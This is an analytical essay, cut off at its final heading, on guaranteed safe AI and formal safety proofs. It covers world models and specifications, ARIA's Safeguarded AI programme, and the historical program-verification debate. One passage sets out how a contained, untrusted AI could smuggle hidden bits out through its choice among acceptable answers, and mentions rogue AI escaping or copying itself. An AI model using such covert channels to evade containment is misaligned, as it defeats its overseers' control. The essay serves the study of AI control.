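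In general, let W be the set of ways in which the world model allows the world to behave, each with its own probabilities, and let ε be the risk that the specification permits. The verifier approves an action *a* only if

*P_w(harm | a) ≤ ε for every w in W.*

This check applies to the action, not the system that proposed it. The AI system can therefore be a huge neural network that nobody understands, as long as it can act only through the verifier. This avoids most of the difficulty of proving things about trained networks, but it makes the safety guarantee depend entirely on W.

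Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at one in a million and one step per second, that is about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. Even a model this accurate supports only a short guarantee, unless someone checks and renews it along the way. The value of δ also has to be established by other means, because it can't be proved within the model.

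### People as a set of possibilities

The robot calculation didn't include a prediction of where the worker would go. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to a general AI system. They propose *nondeterminism* instead, which means specifying a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the proof to cover the whole set. In the example, W contains one probability distribution for every path the worker could take at up to 2 metres per second, and each distribution includes the brake's probability of failure. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian hypotheses are also sets of probability distributions, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work among the mathematics available for this approach.

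A larger set makes the model safer but the system less useful. A worker running at 7 metres per second covers 3.5 metres before the arm stops. The arm would therefore have to brake whenever someone was within about 4 metres, so in a small workshop it would hardly ever move.

This problem is much worse for a chatbot, because a reader might do almost anything after seeing an answer, including something harmful. If the verifier accounted for every possible reader, it would approve hardly any answers. If it assumed that all readers were sensible, it would offer no protection against harm done by those who aren't.

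### Levels of rigour

World models and specifications vary in rigor. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it, not by how feasible it is to build.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
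| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already have | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models that provably overapproximate the laws of physics | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
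| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

A system can mix levels. For example, its designers might have a very rigorous model of its sensors but a much weaker one of the people around it. The specification for the robot arm is at level 3, as are most specifications that engineers already write for controllers.

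Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a Level 4 world model of a physical system would not be enough, even with perfect physics. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. People have to find that out by observation, and the model has to allow for what they don't know.

The higher levels of specification are harder still. For example, a formal requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may match their judgement in normal situations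 but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have this problem, because developers always have to formalise what they want a system to do. A written specification at least gives regulators and the public something definite to dispute. AI could also help improve it, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. The comparison with other methods is fair, but it doesn't make the specification any easier to write.

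### What "guaranteed" can mean

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, one of the original paper's seventeen authors, distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never operate at the same time, as the hoist theorem does. A sound bound might establish that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. The true chance may be lower, but within the model it can't be higher.

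The weakest kind is an asymptotic estimate, a calculation that approaches a correct bound as the computer keeps running. Suppose a verifier estimates risk by simulating possible futures at random, and harm occurs in one of every ten million. After a million simulations, there is a 90% chance that none has included harm and the estimate is still zero. The estimate will approach the true figure with enough time, but nobody can tell from the zero how far off it is. UK AISI's team wants a different kind of asymptotic guarantee, about what a training process will eventually produce rather than how accurately someone has calculated a risk.

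Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and place asymptotic estimates at levels 6 and 7. They think a strong guarantee requires level 8 or above. At level 8, people can use a formula to work out how much of the range of possibilities the verifier has covered so far. Level 9 includes sound bounds and proofs that the probability of failure is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. Yet their definition of a guaranteed safe system also allows asymptotic guarantees, so a system could qualify with either a proof or an estimate that might still be badly wrong.

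This range has caused some confusion. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, describes the advocates as believing that proofs can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martinez Suñe answered that the specification may itself allow some probability of harm, so the approach doesn't rely on 0%. Dickson is right about the paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted people to be sure that an AI system never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. Martinez Suñe is right about the 2024 paper, in which the probability of harm must be quantified but need not be zero.

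### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is harmless?

The DNA synthesiser from the terrorism example became a test case for guaranteed safe AI. In the version by Dalrymple and colleagues, the machine must reject any sequence that someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, an AI system would verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

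Dickson considers this hopeless. According to Ammann, Dickson argues that predicting how virulent a new virus will be requires simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

Ammann agrees that an exact prediction, such as how many times an infected person will cough, would need an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But she thinks it is much easier to show that a virus can't infect people, because a virus has to enter a cell to do so. She proposes modelling how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus is not virulent. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, this would mean running 90,000 small simulations instead of simulating a body.

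The method is meant to be a sound overapproximation, since it treats every virus that can enter a human cell as dangerous. This causes false alarms. Many gene therapies would fail the test because they use a modified virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells, and Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful therapies.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough. However, the test as she first describes it isn't sound. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included only the proteins themselves would leave out how influenza enters. HIV normally has to bind two different surface proteins, one after the other, before it can enter a cell. A test that checked only whether binding any single surface protein was enough for entry could therefore classify HIV as harmless.

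Both gaps look fixable. The model could include the sugars, and the test could flag any strong binding, whether or not it leads to entry. Ammann's fuller proposal screens for binding to human membrane proteins, which should catch HIV. But as with Spectre and Meltdown, someone has to notice an omission before it can be fixed. The simulations would also have to be sound, meaning their only errors would be false alarms.

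Even a perfect test for cell entry would cover only part of the specification, which also mentions toxic chemicals. The bacterial toxin behind toxic shock syndrome does its damage by linking receptors on the outside of immune cells, so it doesn't need to enter them. Someone could order the gene for a toxin like this and put it into bacteria. A virus that killed wheat or rice would also pass the test, and could cause a famine without infecting anyone. Biologists could devise a test for each of these dangers, but the guarantee would cover only the dangers on their list.

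Ammann describes this test as one part of a larger system. Biologists would prepare antibodies against every protein the screening flags, machines would not make sequences for which no antibody can work, and monitoring stations would look for the flagged sequences in the environment. She says current capabilities fall short of this in various ways.

Omohundro described a much simpler scheme in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would keep a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that a rogue AI can't make the machine produce anything else. He wrote that he and his co-authors had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. That is hard to reconcile with either paper he co-wrote. The 2023 paper includes a design system that releases only provably safe designs, and the 2024 paper includes an AI system that verifies the risk of each sequence.

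His version is nevertheless the most practical of the three. It needs no model of the human body, only a comparison with a list and hardware that resists tampering. But the theorem is again about the machine's output, and the board judges which sequences are safe. Researchers would also have to wait for the board's approval before making any sequence that wasn't on the list.

### The limits that proponents accept

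Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out over large numbers of people. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

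Ammann describes the approach as secure containment for a system that people can't trust but want useful work from. It also isn't a way to give AI systems good goals. The systems she has in mind might be able to manipulate people, or escape and copy themselves, but could not discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. The last condition matters because a world model can't include physics that nobody knows.

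A contained system might still send out hidden information through its choice of answer. If 1,024 different delivery schedules all meet the specification, the choice of one can carry 10 bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then send at most one bit, by either giving that answer or declining. She would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. Most practical problems have many acceptable answers. To narrow them to one, the specification could ask for the cheapest schedule, with a fixed rule for ties, but proving that no cheaper one exists is often much harder than finding a good one. A commenter on her post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would still be possible under such restrictions.

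Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, made a broader complaint in another comment. He wrote that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but point to the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He called it "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Ammann's post offers a link between the two arguments. Verified software and better-protected power and water systems would limit the damage that a rogue AI system, or a person using one, could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it only makes the AI's surroundings safer. A chatbot that people talk to directly would still have no guarantee.

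### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has been funding a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, the original plan of early 2024 aimed to demonstrate that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, and invited other teams to apply the results to things like energy networks and clinical trials.

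ARIA dropped most of that plan in November 2025, when it cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. The £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof.

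ARIA then dropped the second phase of its physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, these projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, and the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. In her revised plan, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

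ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for three to six teams that will build software with machine-checked security proofs and one team that will attack it. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week of attacks and one week of review. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires.

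AI has made this sort of work much easier. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

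The zlib theorem relates inputs to outputs, and so will most of what the new teams prove. The call covers attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. It excludes attacks that rely on deceived staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. ARIA is paying for a team of attackers because the specification, the model of the attacker or the trusted base may still be wrong.

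The programme set out to extend proof from software to the physical world, but it has mostly returned to software. ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested the world models in physical systems, so this shift isn't evidence that the models don't work. But Hatfield-Dodds still doesn't have the demonstration he asked for.

The programme has so far produced mainly theory and tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists about twenty theory grants, whose holders were to write a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Several have ended, including one for Kosoy's learning-theoretic work. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both have grants, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry,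 built mathematical models of how the chains operate and begun working with companies. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, from the second half of 2026, says ARIA will name the cybersecurity teams in the coming months. The page reports no physical system running under a guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues defined.

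## The argument that a proof cannot establish a good outcome

Suppose ARIA's programme had delivered a physical system with a proof of safety. A critic could still ask whether the proof shows that things will go well. Computer scientists fought over the same question for ordinary programs, most fiercely between 1979 and 1989, and critics of safety proofs for AI now use much the same argument:

1. A correct proof shows that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification, and nothing more.
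2. What looks like a proof may contain an error.
3. The machine that somebody builds may differ from its design.
4. The world may behave in ways that the model excludes.
5. An outcome may meet the specification and still be bad.
6. Mathematics alone can't rule out all of these possibilities.
7. So a proof alone can't establish that the outcome will be good.

Four gaps therefore separate a proof from a good outcome: the apparent proof may be incorrect, the built machine may differ from the design, the world may differ from the model, and the specification may differ from what people value. The argument is valid, and few people on either side would reject its conclusion. The two sides disagree about how wide each gap is and whether a proof is worth having anyway.

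### Proofs that nobody reads

Program verification was about thirty years old when the dispute began. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. By the 1970s, many computer scientists hoped that proofs would make large programs trustworthy.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that attempts to prove programs correct are bound to fail, mainly because an apparent proof may be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. According to the paper, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues discuss the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, but nobody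 does this with a proof that a program is correct, because such proofs are long and dull. In the paper's example, a programmer feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will ever read those lines, so the programmer can only believe the result blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues also worried about what designers would do with such a result. Designers who are sure that a system is right tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, the failure is massive. They called this the Titanic effect. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs shouldn't have any.

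Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, had already attacked a 1977 conference version of the article. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he wrote that the paper mistook a love of perfection for a claim of perfection. He also objected that it portrayed program proofs as too long and ugly for anyone to want to discuss, when researchers were discussing more elegant ones.

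The journal printed further responses in November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, was glad to learn why he needn't look for formal proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a program without a demonstration of why it is correct is like a mathematical conjecture. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, answered that computers should check proofs. He estimated that a machine running a million instructions per second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours.

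Maurer was right about this. Proof assistants now check every step of very long proofs, and this gap has narrowed more than any of the others. But people still have to read the theorem, and the specification now most needs the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought every proof needed. They pointed out that the specification of a real system can be about as long as the program and may change every day. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates.

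Lamport's later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) is fair. He credits the article with some excellent observations, but objects that it offered a choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic view held only by verification's most naive advocates, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back. The people who assessed the report didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

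Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used this case to distinguish two relationships. Program verification deals with the relationship between a program and a model of the world. Smith argued that nobody had a theory of the other relationship, between the model and the world itself. The system at Thule failed because its designers hadn't allowed for reflections from the moon, and there is no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have revealed this. A simulation wouldn't have revealed it either, because it runs on the same kind of model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof shows "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proof compares two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, and when they disagree, either could be wrong.

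He also claimed that any model somewhat distorts its subject because it has to leave things out. Ladkin (1996) disagreed in *Limiting Program Verification*. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores their weight and colour, but the count is still correct. So a model can be incomplete without being false, which is why a sound overapproximation is possible.

A sound model of the radar at Thule would have allowed for echoes from objects other than missiles. Anyone using it to try to prove that the system raises the alarm only during an attack would have failed, and might have wondered what else reflects radar. This answers Smith's general claim about models, but his example still matters because somebody first has to decide not to assume that every echo comes from a missile.

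Ladkin also suggested putting the doubtful conditions into the theorem, which would then state that if the hardware works and the operators follow their instructions, the system behaves as required. Such a theorem can be rigorous even for a system that depends on people, and researchers have formally specified parts of the manual that Airbus A320 crews follow. The theorem would not establish that its conditions hold, and Ladkin concedes that it may be harder to make sure that operators follow their instructions.

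### Programs on physical machines

In 1969 Tony Hoare, who invented one of the main methods for proving programs correct, looked forward to proofs that would cover a program, its compiler and its hardware. Confidence in the results would then be limited only by the reliability of the electronics. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He reasoned that a proof can settle how an algorithm behaves because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and only experience can show how such a process will behave.

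*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), a letter from ten verification researchers, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". The researchers wrote that their field had never aimed to guarantee absolutely what the hardware would do, and they blamed the editors for publishing a parody of it. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed guarantees of this kind. He distinguished *absolute* verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from *relative* verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless, and in a later online exchange he repeated that he had always accepted it as a branch of applied mathematics.

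So the two sides agreed more than their language suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Smith had said almost exactly the same thing in 1985.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a refutation of the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. Every program, including one running on a physical machine, meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. This is correct, but a specification that excludes nothing is useless, and whether a program meets one that excludes some physical event depends on physics.

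*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) gives a better reply. Newton proved theorems about an idealised world, and his laws are accurate enough to land people on the moon. When observation supports a model, a theorem about the model is a good guide to the world. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that covers all its functions, still tests code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and timing. They also check that the verified interface is the one people intended.

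### Rowhammer

People can exploit differences between a design and the built machine. A computer's main memory, for example, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory restores it many times a second. Suppose a program may write to cells 1 and 3 but not to cell 2, which lies between them and records permissions. In the usual mathematical model of memory, a cell keeps its value until something writes to it, so no sequence of writes to cells 1 and 3 can change cell 2.

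On many real chips, cell 2 can change because each access to a neighbouring cell disturbs it slightly. If a program accesses the neighbours rapidly enough, cell 2 can lose so much charge before the next refresh that its value flips. The program has then altered data it had no permission to touch. This attack is called *rowhammer*. The page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites it as a reason not to expect a proof that a superintelligence will be good. The same page quotes Albert Einstein's 1921 remark that the laws of mathematics are certain only as far as they don't refer to reality, which is close to Fetzer's distinction.

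The proof about cell 2 contains no mistake, but the chip fails under a pattern of access that is very rare in ordinary programs and that an attacker can produce on purpose. Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to systems that can't discover new physical principles just by computing. That limit would not rule out Rowhammer, which needs no new physics.

### The argument applied to AI

MIRI applied the argument to AI in its 2013 post. No computer system can be provably secure or safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the specification captures everything people care about, or that the proof has no error. Rabin's scheme was one of its examples. Another was Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on an early version of RSA encryption, which exploited the error messages returned after failed attempts. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" for an AI with good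 goals. MIRI suggested that when Yudkowsky wrote of proofs, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure and not about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI therefore accepted the critics' conclusion but still wanted the proofs.

Andrew Dickson uses the same argument to reject guaranteed safe AI. He holds that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Ammann quotes his example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code wouldn't stop its software from running as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson likewise expects guarantees about AI to cover at best "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also asks how people could know that the machine in front of them is the one in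 the proof, with the same wiring and no secret backdoor.

This is true of proofs, and Fetzer said it in 1988, but it doesn't show that a useful guarantee is impossible. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold is also about symbols, yet people have good reason to drive across the bridge. The value of a proof depends mainly on whether its model allows everything the real system can do, and that will differ from one subject to another.

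Ammann replies that a sound overapproximation can be right without being exact. Her practical example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation, is less convincing. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot therefore shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not that it is sound, which a guarantee requires. Ammann also suggests using cryptographic authentication to connect a proof to a particular machine, but this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

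### Writing down what people want

The gap between the specification and what people value is the most fundamental of the four. A proof assistant can check a proof, and engineers can check a machine and a model by measurement. A specification can only be checked against what people want, which they often discover by seeing a result they don't like. Maurer wrote in 1979 that one can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but "we have no way of proving what users want". His example was a verified program that sends somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out.

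Smith shows how this can happen even in arithmetic. Suppose a program should split a number C into two factors, and the specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14. So the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, and proves that the next version meets the new specification. It returns −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 works for 14, but no program can meet that requirement for 13, because 13 is prime. The specification also has to cover prime numbers.

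Physical objects are much harder to specify. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A refrigerator that flings things across the room when someone opens the door would meet these terms, while a good one would violate them as soon as a customer unplugged it or put a hot toaster inside. People who sign such contracts use common sense to fill in what the terms leave out, but common sense can't fill the gaps in a formal specification.

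There was evidence in 1979 that this was a practical problem. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote in his letter that adequate testing could always find the serious programming errors, but that errors in the specification cost far more to fix. Neither tests nor proofs reveal those errors, because the program does meet its specification. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which emergency repairs and routine debugging took 17% of maintenance time, while improvements for users took 40%. Some of those improvements must have been new requests rather than corrections. But Leveson, also quoted by egdaylight, later judged that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

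Hill's users could complain, and his programmers could then rewrite the system. Theorists who want a proof before anyone builds powerful AI worry about failures that nobody can correct. Nobody could correct a mistaken specification in those cases either, so the gap between the specification and a good outcome is most serious where the case for a proof is strongest.

It is also unclear whose wishes count. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the president takes this to require a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to require nuclear weapons. Further down, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. A proof could show that the program does this perfectly, but not that doing so leads to peace. MIRI expected specifying a friendly AI to be much harder than specifying security, since it involves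 a lot of philosophy and people are "notoriously bad at philosophy".

### Harm to systems outside the proof

A further difficulty is that much of what people want from a safe system concerns its effects on others. Suppose an AI agent can exchange messages with other people's computers. Its developers might prove that no incoming message, however malicious, can make the agent reveal a password. That proof has to cover every possible message, but only one program, and the developers have all of its code.

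Suppose they want to prove that the agent never damages anybody else's computer. A hospital's database may have an undiscovered fault that corrupts its records when four ordinary requests arrive in a particular order. An agent that happens to send them in that order does harm, though no single request looks suspicious. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of the database that includes the unknown fault, and an equally complete description of every other system the agent might affect, directly or indirectly. Somebody at least has the code for computer systems, but there is no comparable description of the living things that a new strand of DNA might affect.

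Overapproximation is of little use here, as it was with the chatbot's readers. If the model lets an unknown computer do anything at all, the only agent that passes is one that never sends a request.

The developers can do better if the recipients prove things about their own systems. If the hospital proves that its database keeps its records intact whatever requests arrive, the agent's developers don't have to prove anything about those records. This is a good argument for verifying important infrastructure, which ARIA's programme has now turned to. The approach doesn't extend to people, because they have no specifications to verify, and an agent could do a great deal of harm by persuading them to do harmful things.

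### Stated assumptions and named harms

Ammann's general reply to the critics is that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world. She doubts that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than most other strategies. A proof at least forces people to write their assumptions down, so others can challenge them. Smith agreed that this was useful. He thought many simple bugs come from a vague model, and that people often find them while trying to construct a proof.

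But an assumption can be stated openly and still escape notice. For decades, formal models of memory included the rule that writing to one cell leaves the others unchanged, until the published rowhammer attack showed that it could fail. The rule had looked like a definition of memory rather than a claim about electricity. So Ammann's reply works as a comparison with methods that leave their assumptions unstated, but it gives less assurance about any particular proof, because someone still has to question the right assumption.

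She also replies that a safety specification doesn't need to include everything people value. It can name the states a system must stay out of, and a separate requirement can cover how well the system does its job. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a robot arm shouldn't hit anyone. This is a good answer to the suggestion that specification has to wait until philosophers agree, but it gives up the original goal, because a proof that certain harms won't happen within the model doesn't show that the outcome will be good. Some harms are also easy to name but hard to define. A proof can use the requirement that voltage stay above a given level, but "the system must not manipulate voters" would first need a precise definition.

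### How much a perfect proof is worth

Some invented numbers show what a proof can and can't add. Suppose there is a 90% chance that anything that meets the specification is safe. Given that, there is a 90% chance that the model allows everything the world will do. Given both, there is a 99% chance that the built system matches its design. Suppose also that the proof is certainly correct. The system is safe if all three conditions hold, so

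*P(safe) ≥ 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80.*

The conditions don't have to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The result is a minimum because a system may be safe even when a condition fails. If the chance of safety in that case is *q*, the total is about 0.80 + 0.20*q*. For a hoist, *q* might be close to 1, since a small omission in the specification would seldom matter. For an AI system that searches hard for the plan with the best score, *q* would probably be much lower, because the best plan may be one that exploits the omission.

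More work on the proof would not raise the minimum, and flawless hardware would raise it only to 0.81. Increasing confidence in the specification from 90% to 99% would raise it to 0.88, and doing the same for the model as well would raise it to 0.97.

The proof still adds a lot in this example. If the developers had only an informal argument that the design meets the specification, with a 70% chance of being right, the minimum would be about 0.56. So the critique shows that people are wrong to promise that a proof can make anyone certain of a good outcome, but it doesn't show that a proof has no value. How much real proofs add has to be learned from experience. In their response to the letters of 1979, De Millo and colleagues complained that there was no objective evidence that verification was even as effective as casual testing. There is some evidence now, and Paulson reads it as suggesting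 that bugs don't turn up in the verified code.

A proof can also make a system less safe if people trust it too much. Suppose the system has an emergency stop, and *q* is 0.9 with the stop in place. The chance that the system is safe is then about 96% with the informal argument and about 98% with the proof. If the designers remove the stop because the system is "verified", and *q* falls to 0.4, the chance drops to about 88%, which is worse than before they had a proof. The designers can avoid this problem, called the Titanic effect, by keeping the stop.

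## Views on which proof is the wrong standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's knowledge, but they don't ask for a proof of safety. Other researchers also reject the demand for proof, but they think developers should keep building step by step and rely on tests, monitoring and repair.

### Opposing superintelligence without asking for a proof

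Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It when asked whether AI must be provably safe. They think nobody could prove that a superintelligence will be good, probably not even in principle, because the person writing the proof might be wrong about how the world works. Even if such a proof were possible, they doubt it would be worth what it would take. They approve of society taking justified risks.

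They object that this risk is enormous. They expect a superintelligence grown by today's methods to have drives only loosely related to what its operators intended, and expect that to end in disaster by default. They compare AI to a car whose problem is that it is heading for a cliff, not that its seatbelts are faulty. MIRI's statement *The Problem* describes a similar view held by its research scientists, that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

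Yudkowsky and Soares are rejecting the demand for a proof that things will go well. When MIRI held in 2013 that a design nobody has proved correct "definitely won't work", it was probably thinking of proofs about an AI's internal structure, so the two positions are probably compatible. Theory can still be essential on this view. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that for some parts of a powerful system, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. It also warns that a science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment.

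The problem, then, is a lack of understanding. A proof would be one sign of understanding, because it is hard to prove anything useful about a system that nobody understands.

### Two claims behind the demand

In an online discussion in 2019, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, distinguished two claims that people conflate when they ask for "proof-level guarantees". The *normative claim* is that building powerful AI without such a guarantee is irresponsible, given how bad extinction would be. The *empirical claim* is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people run a powerful AI system without something like a proof that it will be beneficial. Shah had met people who at first agreed with the empirical claim but turned out to hold only the normative one.

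Let *p* be the probability that a system causes a catastrophe, and *t* the highest acceptable probability. The empirical claim is that *p* is close to 1 without a proof. The normative claim is that without a proof, nobody can be confident enough that *p* is below *t*. The value of *t* depends on how bad extinction would be, what people lose by waiting, and whether AI would reduce other dangers. The value of *p* depends on whether training produces the intended goals and whether small failures give warning of large ones.

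Shah rejected the empirical claim. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from the people most worried about this risk. But a 10% chance of extinction is far more than anyone would accept from a power station, so a person could share his estimate and still think that building advanced AI is irresponsible. Shah was unsure about the normative claim, and thought it made little difference to his work because he expected developers to go ahead with less confidence than they should want.

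In the invented example above, even a perfect proof guaranteed only about an 80% chance of safety, because the specification or the model might be wrong. If *t* is one in a thousand, a proof alone isn't enough, which is a problem for the normative claim. The claim makes more sense as a demand for a level of confidence, whether or not that confidence comes from a proof. In Shah's example, travellers can be confident of catching a flight without proving that their plan will work, and without having learned the plan by missing flights.

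Yudkowsky and Soares hold neither claim exactly as Shah worded it. They think *p* is close to 1 because people know so little, not because a proof is missing. Steve Omohundro comes closer to the empirical claim. In a comment on Ammann's reply to the critics, he wrote that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness. That is a strong reason to verify the software that such an AI might attack, but it doesn't show that an unproved AI would attack anything.

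### Building step by step

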